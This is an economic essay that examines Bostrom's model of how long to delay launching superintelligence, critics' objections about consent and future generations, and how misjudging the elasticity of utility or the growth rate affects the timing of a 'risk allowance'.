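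For the last of these, he applies the same constant-elasticity formula to discounted years of life instead of consumption, with an elasticity of 0.26 from health economics. Doubling the length of a life then reduces the value of a further year by 16 percent, while doubling consumption with γ at 1.25 reduces the value of a further dollar by 58 percent. The next table adds the complications one at a time, with safety work removing 10 percent of the risk each year.

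| | Delay if the risk today is 20% | Delay if the risk today is 50% | Risk at launch in the 50% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| And life twice as good after launch | launch now | 6.7 years | 25% |
| And diminishing value of extra years | 1 year | 8.4 years | 21% |

None of these changes brings the risk at launch anywhere near 1 percent.

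A constant death rate of 2.5 percent overstates the deaths during a short delay. It gives the right average remaining lifespan, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are not yet old. At that lower rate, with the same safety progress and no discounting, waiting a little longer is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 6 percent, rather than the 19 percent implied by the 2.5 percent rate. The loss from waiting rises later, as today's population ages.

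### Fast to the harbour, slow to the berth

Safety work may not progress at a constant rate. Bostrom expects moderate progress until a system capable of general human-level work exists, then very rapid progress for weeks or months, because researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. He expects fast progress for about another year, then very slow progress once the easy problems run out.

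The formula shows why this leads to a short pause at the end. With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after launch, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to 5 percent if safety work halves the risk every year. That threshold rises to 25 percent if safety work removes only a tenth of the risk a year, and to 53 percent if it removes 2 percent a year. So the pause often ends because safety progress has slowed, even though the risk may still be high.

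Bostrom finds that the best pause in most of his scenarios lasts months or a few years. In some of them, people should also reach the dangerous capability sooner than they otherwise would, so that a burst of safety progress can start earlier. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to hurry depends on that burst happening. In Gan's model, a late pause was usually not clearly better than an early one.

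A fixed launch date is also worse than a rule that responds to evidence. Bostrom adds safety tests, one each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and wait after failures. This only helps if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when a test fails.

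He also warns that real pauses can go wrong. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones, a ban in one country may move the work to a less careful country, and a temporary halt may become permanent. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, ending it may cause a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI capabilities. He therefore says his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

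### Do only people now alive count?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a mathematician who has also written on existential risk, finds that disclaimer too convenient. Bostrom built much of the case for protecting humanity's long-term future, but here he leaves future generations out. Haggstrom calls this a motte-and-bailey, a bold claim that its author can swap for a modest one when challenged. He expects readers to take away a case for speed, while Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. When another critic also predicted that readers would take away a case for speed, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

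Bostrom replies that he would not endorse the view on its own. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it useful to work out each part separately. He also points out that voters and governments put little weight on people who might live thousands of years from now, so a view that ignores future generations is closer to ordinary politics than the views in his earlier papers.

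That is a fair defence of the exercise, but the results change a lot if people care about future generations. Suppose people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live after them. If the risk is 50 percent today and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the longest delay they would accept grows from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19 to 6 percent. Parents could make that sacrifice because they care whether their grandchildren will have children, without any moral theory about future generations.

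Bostrom says in a footnote that the chance of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The 97 percent cutoff would then justify a launch that was certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and gave 1,400 years each to the other three, a trade almost nobody would accept.

Haggstrom also objects that the analysis measures how well people's lives go, not what they want. Most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of being killed in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000. He would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom does not mention consent. This is his strongest objection, because patients choose whether to have an operation, whereas here a few companies or governments would choose for everyone, including people who would rather have their remaining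 40 years.

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should prefer an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable people should. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. But he assumes in his calculations that everyone gets the long life. If only one person in ten did, and the rest lived as long as people do now, the cutoff would drop from 97 to 77 percent.

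### Longer lives without superintelligence

Other critics objected that people might live longer even without superintelligence. Ordinary medical research might slow ageing, perhaps with help from narrower AI systems, and some people hope that later doctors will be able to revive people frozen after death. The paper examines a variation in which the death rate falls but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

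Leaving out ordinary medical progress affects the best launch date much more than the choice between launching today and never launching. If ordinary medicine doubled remaining life expectancy to 80 years, the highest risk at which launching today beats never launching would fall only from 97 to 94 percent. With a 50 percent risk and safety work that removes a tenth of it a year, the same doubling would lengthen the best delay from 9.4 years to 15.

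In reply to critics, Bostrom agreed that progress on ageing or cryonics would justify a longer wait for a safer launch. If people became confident that the death rate from ageing would fall by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to no more deaths among them than waiting ten years does today. He doubts that the death rate will fall that far soon, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. He also told critics that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, and that if AI might speed up medicine as it develops, this is one more reason to put any pause as late as possible.

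### The people who die waiting

A later cure may save more people than an earlier one, but it can't save those who have already died. Suppose a society could spend part of its allowance now on an AI that finds treatments preventing 1 percent of all deaths, about 620,000 a year. If it waits fifteen years, about 9.3 million people die whom those treatments would have saved. But suppose taking the same risk then would produce treatments that prevent 2 percent of deaths. By year 30 both choices would have saved the same number of lives, and after that waiting would have saved more.

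Whether this is worthwhile depends on whose lives count. If every life counts equally, whenever it is lived, the condition above applies and is easy to meet. If only people now alive count, the death rate *m*₀ acts as an extra discount rate, because fewer of them are alive to benefit each year. The table shows how fast benefits per unit of risk must grow each year to justify waiting, assuming ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1.5 for goods, and the death rate is Bostrom's 2.5 percent.

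| What a unit of risk buys | Consumption grows 2% a year | Consumption grows 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 4% | 13% |
| Lives, counting everyone whenever born | 0.7% | below zero |
| Lives, counting only people now alive | 3.2% | 2.2% |

With the actual death rate of about 0.8 percent, the last row would start at 1.4 and 0.4 percent. In the example, the lives saved double in fifteen years, or grow 4.6 percent a year, which on either view is enough to justify waiting. If they grew only 2 percent a year, someone who counts everyone would still wait, but someone who counts only the living and uses Bostrom's death rate would not.

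A fixed allowance makes the conflict sharper. If the risk of a launch is 20 percent today and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a society with a 1 percent allowance has to wait 28 years. At Bostrom's death rate, half of the people now alive would have died by then. A rich society can send money to people who are still poor, but it cannot compensate someone who died in year 10 of a disease that doctors could cure in year 28.

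## How much is lost if the elasticity or the growth rate is guessed wrong?

Nobody can estimate γ or future growth precisely, so a society will almost certainly plan its risk-taking with the wrong values. Whether this matters depends mostly on how much consumption comes from AI.

### When AI supplies everything

The first case is the economy in which AI provides all consumption, with a twenty-year allowance, benefits per unit of risk that grow 10 percent a year and ρ at 1 percent. The best schedule cuts risk-taking by 5.5 percent a year if γ is 2 and raises it by 8 percent a year if γ is 0.5. A society unsure of γ might also spend the allowance evenly.

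To put a price on a mistake, ask how much of the allowance a society could have thrown away at the start and still done as well, if it had spent the rest on the best schedule. Multiplying the allowance by a factor λ multiplies consumption at every date by λ, and so multiplies total wellbeing by λ^(1−γ). If *W* is total wellbeing on the schedule the society follows and *W\** is total wellbeing on the best one, then the share wasted is

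$$1-\lambda = 1-\left(\frac{W}{W^{*}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

For example, suppose γ is 2 and the society spends evenly. If the allowance and today's benefit per unit both equal 1, total wellbeing is −161.7, compared with −147.1 on the best schedule. The ratio gives a λ of 0.91, so even spending wastes 9 percent of the allowance. The table repeats the calculation for the other cases. (When γ is 1, wellbeing is a logarithm and the formula becomes a difference instead of a ratio.)

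| True γ | Falls 5.5% a year | Even | Rises 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 5% | 0 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.2% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 0.5% | 4% | 29% |
| 2 | 0 | 9% | 42% |

Planning for a γ of 0.5 when it is really 2 loses three times as much as the reverse mistake, even though both schedules are 13.5 percentage points a year away from the right one.

The reason is how each schedule affects people when they consume least. On the rising schedule, first-day consumption is only a quarter of what it would be on the falling one, so if γ is 2, an extra dollar that day is worth about 17 times as much as on the falling schedule. On the falling schedule, people on the last day consume about a quarter of what they would on the rising one. But if γ is 0.5, that makes an extra dollar worth only about twice as much, so people with a low γ don't much mind having their consumption at the wrong time.

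A rough formula covers all of these cases. If the chosen rate of change differs from the best one by *d* a year and the window lasts *T* years, the share wasted is approximately

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\, d^{2}\, \frac{T^{2}}{12}$$

The formula has no linear term in *d* because a unit of risk is worth the same at every date on the best schedule, so moving a little of it to another date loses almost nothing. Halving the error therefore cuts the loss to a quarter. For even spending, the formula gives a loss of 10 percent when γ is 2 and 5 percent when γ is 0.5, close to the exact figures. It overstates the loss from the biggest mistakes, giving 61 percent instead of 42 for the worst one in the table. It also implies that the same error causes about four times as much loss over forty years as over twenty.

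Small errors in γ waste very little of the allowance. A society that plans for a γ of 1.25, in the middle of the working range, cuts its risk-taking by 2.8 percent a year. If γ turns out to be 1 or 1.5, it wastes at most half a percent of its allowance. It wastes 2 percent if γ is 2 and 9 percent if γ is 0.5.

Misjudging how fast AI will improve also wastes little of the allowance. If γ is 2 and benefits improve by 2 percent a year instead of the expected 10, the schedule that falls 5.5 percent a year wastes 5 percent of the allowance. If γ is 1, the mistake wastes nothing, because the best schedule is the same at any rate of improvement.

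### When AI adds a little

The losses are far larger when the allowance buys only a small addition to what people already have, because the best plan is then to spend everything on the first day or the last, and a society can pick the wrong day.

If consumption grows 8 percent a year for other reasons and the other numbers stay the same, the break-even elasticity is 1.125. The table shows the share of the allowance wasted over the same twenty years.

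| True γ | All on the first day | Even | All on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 18% | 9% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 25% | 45% |
| 2 | 0 | 46% | 75% |

Spending the allowance evenly wastes 46 percent when γ is 2, five times as much as before. Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 hardly mattered in an economy that ran on AI, but here it reverses the right answer.

A mistake about growth can waste even more of the allowance. Suppose γ is 1.5 and the society expects consumption to grow 8 percent a year, so it spends everything on the first day. If consumption actually grows 2 percent, it wastes 70 percent of its allowance. Suppose instead that it expects 2 percent and holds everything until the last day. If growth is actually 8 percent, it wastes 45 percent.

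These losses are smaller if each extra unit of risk taken in the same year brings the society less benefit. In the earlier example, where the benefit rises with the square root of the risk, planning for 2 percent growth when it is really 8 percent, or the reverse, loses 23 percent.

These percentages are shares of very different amounts, and mistakes about timing waste the largest share of the allowance when the allowance matters least. At 100 dollars for each tenth of a percentage point, a 1 percent allowance spent today is worth 1,000 dollars to each person. Wasting three quarters of it is a one-time loss of 750 dollars each, or about 2 percent of a year's consumption. In the economy that runs on AI, wasting 9 percent of the allowance is like losing 9 percent of everything people consume in each of the twenty years.

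### Planning for average growth

So far the society has planned for a single growth rate, which may be wrong. A better plan would allow for several possible rates from the start, and doing so favours waiting.

Suppose consumption is equally likely to grow 2 percent a year or 8 percent a year, while the benefit per unit of risk grows 10 percent a year in either case. A planner who used the average, 5 percent, would calculate a break-even elasticity of 1.8. If the elasticity γ is 2, the planner would spend the allowance immediately, because a unit worth 100 dollars now would be worth 86 dollars after fifteen years.

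If growth is equally likely to be 2 percent or 8 percent, rather than certain to be 5 percent, the saved unit is worth 212 dollars in the first case and 35 in the second. The average is 123 dollars, so the society should wait. Allowing for both possibilities raises the break-even elasticity over fifteen years from 1.8 to about 2.5.

The average value of a saved unit is higher than its value at average growth because slow growth raises the value more than fast growth lowers it. The unit can lose at most its whole value if people become very rich, but if they stay about as poor as they are now, it can be worth several times its value at average growth. In that respect, saving the allowance works like insurance against slow growth. Gollier (1997), in *Discounting an Uncertain Future*, studied the same effect in discount rates for public projects and proved that, under common assumptions about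 preferences, uncertainty about growth lowers the best rate, and lowers it more for benefits further away.

Waiting also lets the society learn the growth rate before it spends. Suppose the rate becomes clear after five years. The society then keeps saving until year 15 if growth is slow, or spends the allowance immediately if growth is fast, when a unit is still worth 70 dollars. This raises the average value of a saved unit from 123 to 141 dollars, but only if the society acts on what it learns. A society that spent everything on the first day can't adjust, because it can't take back the risk.

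### When benefits rise with incomes

In that example the benefit grew 10 percent a year whether people became rich or not. It is more likely that the two go together, since rapid progress in AI would raise incomes and also make the next step in AI more useful. Suppose the benefit per unit of risk is proportional to *c*^κ, where κ is the percentage by which the benefit rises when consumption is 1 percent higher. If *c* measures consumption as a multiple of today's, a unit saved until date *t* is worth

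$$e^{-\rho t}\; E\!\left[c(t)^{\kappa-\gamma}\right]$$

times what it would be worth now, where *E* is the average over all the possible futures. The exponent combines the two forces. In a future where people are richer, a unit buys more by the power κ, and each dollar of it matters less by the power γ.

If growth is certain, waiting is better when (κ − γ)g_c is larger than ρ, so κ has to be larger than γ. If growth is uncertain and consumption is e^(*gt*), the term being averaged is e^((κ−γ)*gt*), which is convex in *g* whether κ is above or below γ. By Jensen's inequality, its average over several growth rates is higher than its value at the average growth rate. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore raises the value of waiting unless κ equals γ, when it makes no difference.

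The table shows what happens to a unit worth 100 dollars today if the society holds it for fifteen years, with γ at 1.5 and ρ at 1 percent.

| κ | Growth is 5% for certain | Growth is 2% or 8%, equally likely | Share of the value that comes from the fast future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $28 | $35 | 21% |
| 1 | $59 | $61 | 39% |
| 1.5 | $86 | $86 | 50% |
| 2 | $125 | $128 | 61% |
| 3 | $265 | $328 | 79% |

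In the row for κ = 2, the benefit still grows 10 percent a year if consumption grows 5 percent, but it grows 4 percent a year in the slow future and 16 percent in the fast one. Uncertainty raises the value of the unit only from 125 to 128 dollars, compared with 155 if the benefit grew 10 percent a year in both futures. The unit still buys more on average, but it loses most of its value as insurance because it buys the most when people need it least.

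(This is all for a given average growth rate. If uncertainty instead left average consumption unchanged, it would lower the value of waiting when κ is between γ and γ + 1.)

Climate economists have worked on this question for longer, because cutting emissions also costs something now and brings benefits that depend on how rich people become. They call κ the climate beta, and it could be positive or negative. If technology advances quickly, the economy grows, emits more carbon and suffers more damage, so cutting emissions is worth most in rich futures and the beta is positive. If the climate turns out to be very sensitive to carbon, the high damage makes people poorer, so cutting emissions is worth most in poor futures and the beta is negative.

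Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018), in *The climate beta*, tested which effect is larger by running a standard climate-economy model 50,000 times with ten uncertain inputs and comparing the benefit of removing one billion tonnes of carbon dioxide with consumption at each date. Uncertainty about technology dominated, and the beta was close to 1 for about a century.

They also found, surprisingly, that a higher beta makes a project more valuable in almost any realistic case. Investors demand a higher return from assets that pay off in good times, but in a growing economy a project with a high beta also pays much more on average. With γ at 2 and the growth and volatility of the United States over the past century, the larger average payoff outweighs the higher required return for any beta above about −10. The value of a saved unit also rises with each row of the table.

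For AI, κ is probably at least 1, since discoveries are worth more in a bigger economy, and the weak-link model suggests a higher value. κ could be lower if safe AI makes people rich by taking the best opportunities first. Nobody has estimated κ for AI, and the climate result can't be used instead because it came from a model in which damage is roughly proportional to income. Dietz and colleagues show that beta is about 1 lower in a simplified model where damage is a fixed amount.

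### Ordinary ups and downs matter less than the trend

Future consumption is uncertain because it fluctuates from year to year and because its long-run growth rate is unknown. Yearly fluctuations partly cancel, so the variance they add to log consumption grows in proportion to time. An error about the growth rate pushes in the same direction every year, so the variance it adds grows with the square of time. Over fifteen years, yearly volatility of 4 percent adds 0.024 to the variance, while not knowing whether the growth rate is 2 or 8 percent adds 0.20, more than eight times as much.

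Gollier (2015), in *Evaluation of long-dated assets*, derived how an unknown trend affects discount rates. As the benefit gets further away, the proper discount rate falls if κ is less than half of γ and rises if κ is between half of γ and γ. In an example with γ at 2 and a trend somewhere between 0 and 3 percent, the switch from falling to rising rates occurs at a κ of 1.

If κ is, say, 1.5, this does not justify spending early, because the discount rate applies to the expected benefit, and uncertainty raises that benefit by more than it raises the discounting. Traeger explains more generally in *What's the Rate?* that falling and rising discount rates come from different effects of risk and can exist together, and that both make distant payoffs more attractive. For a risk allowance, it is safer to calculate the average value directly, as in the table, than to use a discount rate.

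Gollier also shows that when κ is below γ, good news about future growth lowers the value of an asset that pays out in the future, because people will need the money less. If AI's benefits behave the same way, a credible forecast of an economic boom should make a society more willing to spend its allowance now, even though the boom will also make each unit of risk more productive.

### Forecasts from 2 percent to 30

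Economists mostly don't expect a boom. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI experts from companies and policy institutes, forecasters with a proven record and members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s. If AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected 3.5 percent and the median AI expert 5.3 percent. The economists put the chance of progress that rapid at 14 percent.

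Their main reason for expecting so little was that new technologies spread slowly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, some also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, which has never happened. The experts disagreed mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. This makes it harder to decide how to spend the allowance than a disagreement about timing would, because it concerns g_c, and watching AI improve will not settle it.

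Some forecasts are lower still. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses his work for a scenario in which the world economy grows 2.19 percent a year instead of 2.07, which barely changes the break-even elasticity. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) extrapolates from experiments with consultants, analysts and managers, and estimates that productivity will rise about 20 percent over a decade, or 1.8 percent a year. Estimates based on history may be too low, because the data largely treat AI as one more kind of information technology, as *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) points out.

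At the other extreme, Karger and colleagues cite a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows more than 18 percent a year, and Tom Davidson's work on growth of around 30 percent. Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested that growth could reach 30 percent by the end of this decade.

The next table shows the break-even elasticities for these forecasts, with ρ at 1 percent. The survey forecasts are reduced by an assumed population growth of half a percentage point a year. The third column holds growth in benefits at the middle estimate of 6 percent, whatever the economy does. That estimate included 2 points for economic growth and 4 for wider automation, so in the last column benefits grow 4 points faster than consumption.

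| Forecast | Consumption growth per person | Break-even γ, benefits grow 6% | Break-even γ, benefits grow 4 points faster than consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, overall | 2% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress | 4.8% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Korinek's model | 18% | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Davidson | 30% | 0.2 | 1.1 |

With either of the economists' forecasts, a society should wait if γ is anywhere from 1 to 1.5. If the AI experts are right about rapid progress, the answer depends on whether the benefits grow as fast as the economy. If economic growth is explosive but the benefits grow at only 6 percent, the society should spend its allowance at once, whatever γ is in that range.

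In the last column, the break-even elasticity gets closer to 1 as growth speeds up but never falls below it. So spending early is still better at a γ of 1.25 if growth is explosive, but a wrong guess loses much less value. In Korinek's case, a unit of risk saved for fifteen years loses about 20 percent of its value if the benefits grow 4 percentage points faster than the economy, and 93 percent if they grow only 6 percent a year.

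Explosive growth would also change which calculation applies. At 30 percent a year, consumption would rise about 400-fold in twenty years. If that growth came from taking the risk, AI would supply nearly all consumption, and a wrong guess about γ would waste the modest shares in the first table of this section. The larger losses apply if most of the growth comes from AI that the society can run without using its allowance.

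The survey also gives a reason to be wary of using average growth at all. In the economists' rapid scenario, the American economy is 25 percent larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast, but the median household's income is only 7 percent higher. That income reaches 100,000 dollars, up from about 80,600 in 2023, or growth of 0.8 percent a year. The richest tenth of households own 80 percent of the wealth. This is close to the earlier case in which some people stay poor while the average rises sharply. That case favoured waiting if everyone shared the later benefits equally.

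Finally, relying on the average growth rate can give the wrong answer when growth is uncertain. Consider someone who thinks 2 percent growth most likely but gives a 14 percent chance to 30 percent growth. (This is not the economists' view, since they expect modest growth even if AI progresses rapidly.) With γ at 1.5, a unit worth 100 dollars today and saved for fifteen years is worth 135 dollars if growth is slow and almost nothing if it is explosive, or 116 dollars on average. Saving it is therefore better unless the chance of explosive growth is above 26 percent. Using the average growth rate of about 6 percent would instead favor spending the allowance now for any γ in the working range, because the break-even elasticity would be 0.84 if benefits grow 6 percent a year.
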